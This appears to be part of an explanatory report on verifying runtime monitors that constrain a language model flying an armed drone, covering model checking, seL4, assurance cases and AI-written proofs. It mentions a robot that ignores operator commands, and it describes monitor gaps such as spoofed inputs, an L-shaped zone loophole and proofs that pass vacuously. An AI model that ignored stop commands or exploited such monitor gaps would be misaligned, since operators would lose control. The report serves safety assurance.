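Model checking suits the monitor because the learned software doesn't have to be modeled. An engineer replaces the language model with a component that may send any command at any moment, and checks that no forbidden command reaches the autopilot. If the property holds for that component, it holds for every language model of any size. The proof assumes that all commands pass through the monitor and that no other program can change the monitor.

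The operating system has to guarantee this separation. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what memory each program may use and which programs may communicate. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its code matches its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code.

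DARPA's HACMS programme, which began in 2012, put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, Boeing's Little Bird. DARPA gave a team of hackers six weeks and access to one part of the helicopter's computer system. They could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight. This was strong evidence that seL4 kept the parts of the system separate, but the proof of seL4 didn't cover whether the flight software made sensible decisions.

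A monitor also can't account for facts missing from its inputs. On the armed drone, it would miss the classifier's mistakes, such as a bus labelled as a tank. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals, the monitor may keep the drone inside the wrong area.

The monitor's own rule can be incomplete too. For example, a monitor for an L-shaped permitted zone might check only that each destination is inside the zone. A straight flight from one arm of the L to the other could then cut across the forbidden corner. A model checker would find this fault only if the model included the route as well as the destination.

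DroneServer restricts the language model but doesn't alert the operator when it blocks a command from the model. Ramos Silva and Burke contrast this with proposed guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, in which an independent oversight system restricts the model and alerts the operator. Operators need the alert because repeated commands to leave the zone are a reason to stop trusting the language model. Ramos Silva and Burke also cite an EASA draft under which a general-purpose language model must not contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. A manufacturer would then have to base its safety claims on the monitor and a separate way of stopping the aircraft, not on the language model.

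### Putting different kinds of evidence together

Assessing an armed drone would require evidence about its monitor, classifier, radio link and operator, and no single method can supply all of it. An assurance case can combine several kinds of evidence to support one broad claim, as Arkin and colleagues proposed. In the worked example, the claim might be that the drone attacks only what its operator has good reason to attack.

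| Smaller claim | Evidence | When to reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No shot without a current consent, inside the zone and the time window | Model checking | After any change to the firing software |
| Consent reaches the drone within 4 seconds or not at all | Tests of the radio link, including under jamming | If the logs show longer delays |
| Most nominated objects are lawful targets | Trials with a realistic mix of objects | If the drone moves to an area with more civilian traffic |
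| Operators reject most wrong nominations | Exercises with planted errors | If operators get more nominations per minute than in the exercises |

The last row is human-factors evidence, which concerns how people perform with the equipment and can't come from a proof about the software. If operators approve everything in the exercises, the proof in the first row is still correct, but the broad claim fails.

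Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose keeping an assurance case up to date after the system enters service. A label would link each claim to its evidence. If a runtime monitor detected that an assumption no longer held, or confidence in a claim fell below a set threshold, the software would reopen the claim for review. So far they have built the part for the design stage, a tool that rewrites parts of the argument when results from the model checker PRISM change.

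Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Above one radiation threshold it slows down, and above a higher one it stops and waits for people to retrieve it. In both modes it ignores the operator's commands, in case they are unsafe. A model checker could confirm that the robot ignores them, but not whether it should, which is a question about human control. A weapon should ignore an order to fire outside its zone but, as the disaster-team example showed, never an order to stop. The assurance case should therefore list the commands that the weapon must always obey.

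Farrell and colleagues describe a more complete combination of checks for the underwater vehicle that follows pipes. Engineers verified networks that interpret its sonar images, as well as parts of its steering system. They added simulations, runtime monitoring and a structured assurance argument. They also account for uncertainty about the surroundings, such as ocean currents, in calculations made during operation.

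### Cheaper proofs and the choice of property

Proofs for one small kernel took twenty person-years, more than most projects could spare, but AI has sharply reduced the labor required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from a collaboration with the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

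An AI's mistakes matter less when it writes proofs than in most of its other work. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separate program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones, so the AI has to try again. A drone's monitor is a good candidate for this approach because it is short, deterministic and much simpler than the software it watches.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the Anthropic proofs cover 239 entry points, places where testers normally feed in large numbers of random inputs. The proofs apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a model of the processor and operating system. Under those conditions, the programs end normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Almost any program should meet that requirement, so nobody had to write down what each library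 was for. But a drone's monitor needs requirements specific to the mission, such as where the drone may fly and whose consent counts.

Choosing those requirements is now the harder part. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but independent evidence supports their argument. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which an AI writes programs in a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separately defined requirement, and 94.7% stated no required result.

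A proof can still be useful without a link to a separate requirement, because a programmer can also write a sensible requirement directly into the program. But adding the link doesn't guarantee that the program is correct. Vempaty and colleagues tested their own system, which ties every proof to a requirement, and between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the requirement is only that the answer must not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

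They recommend testing the requirement itself by giving it wrong answers and seeing whether it rejects them. Planners could do the same for the armed drone by listing shots that must never happen, such as one at a bus inside the zone while the operator's consent is still current. The permission property allows that shot, and proving the same property with less effort would not rule it out. The planners would have to decide what else the drone must establish before it fires and whether its sensors can do so.
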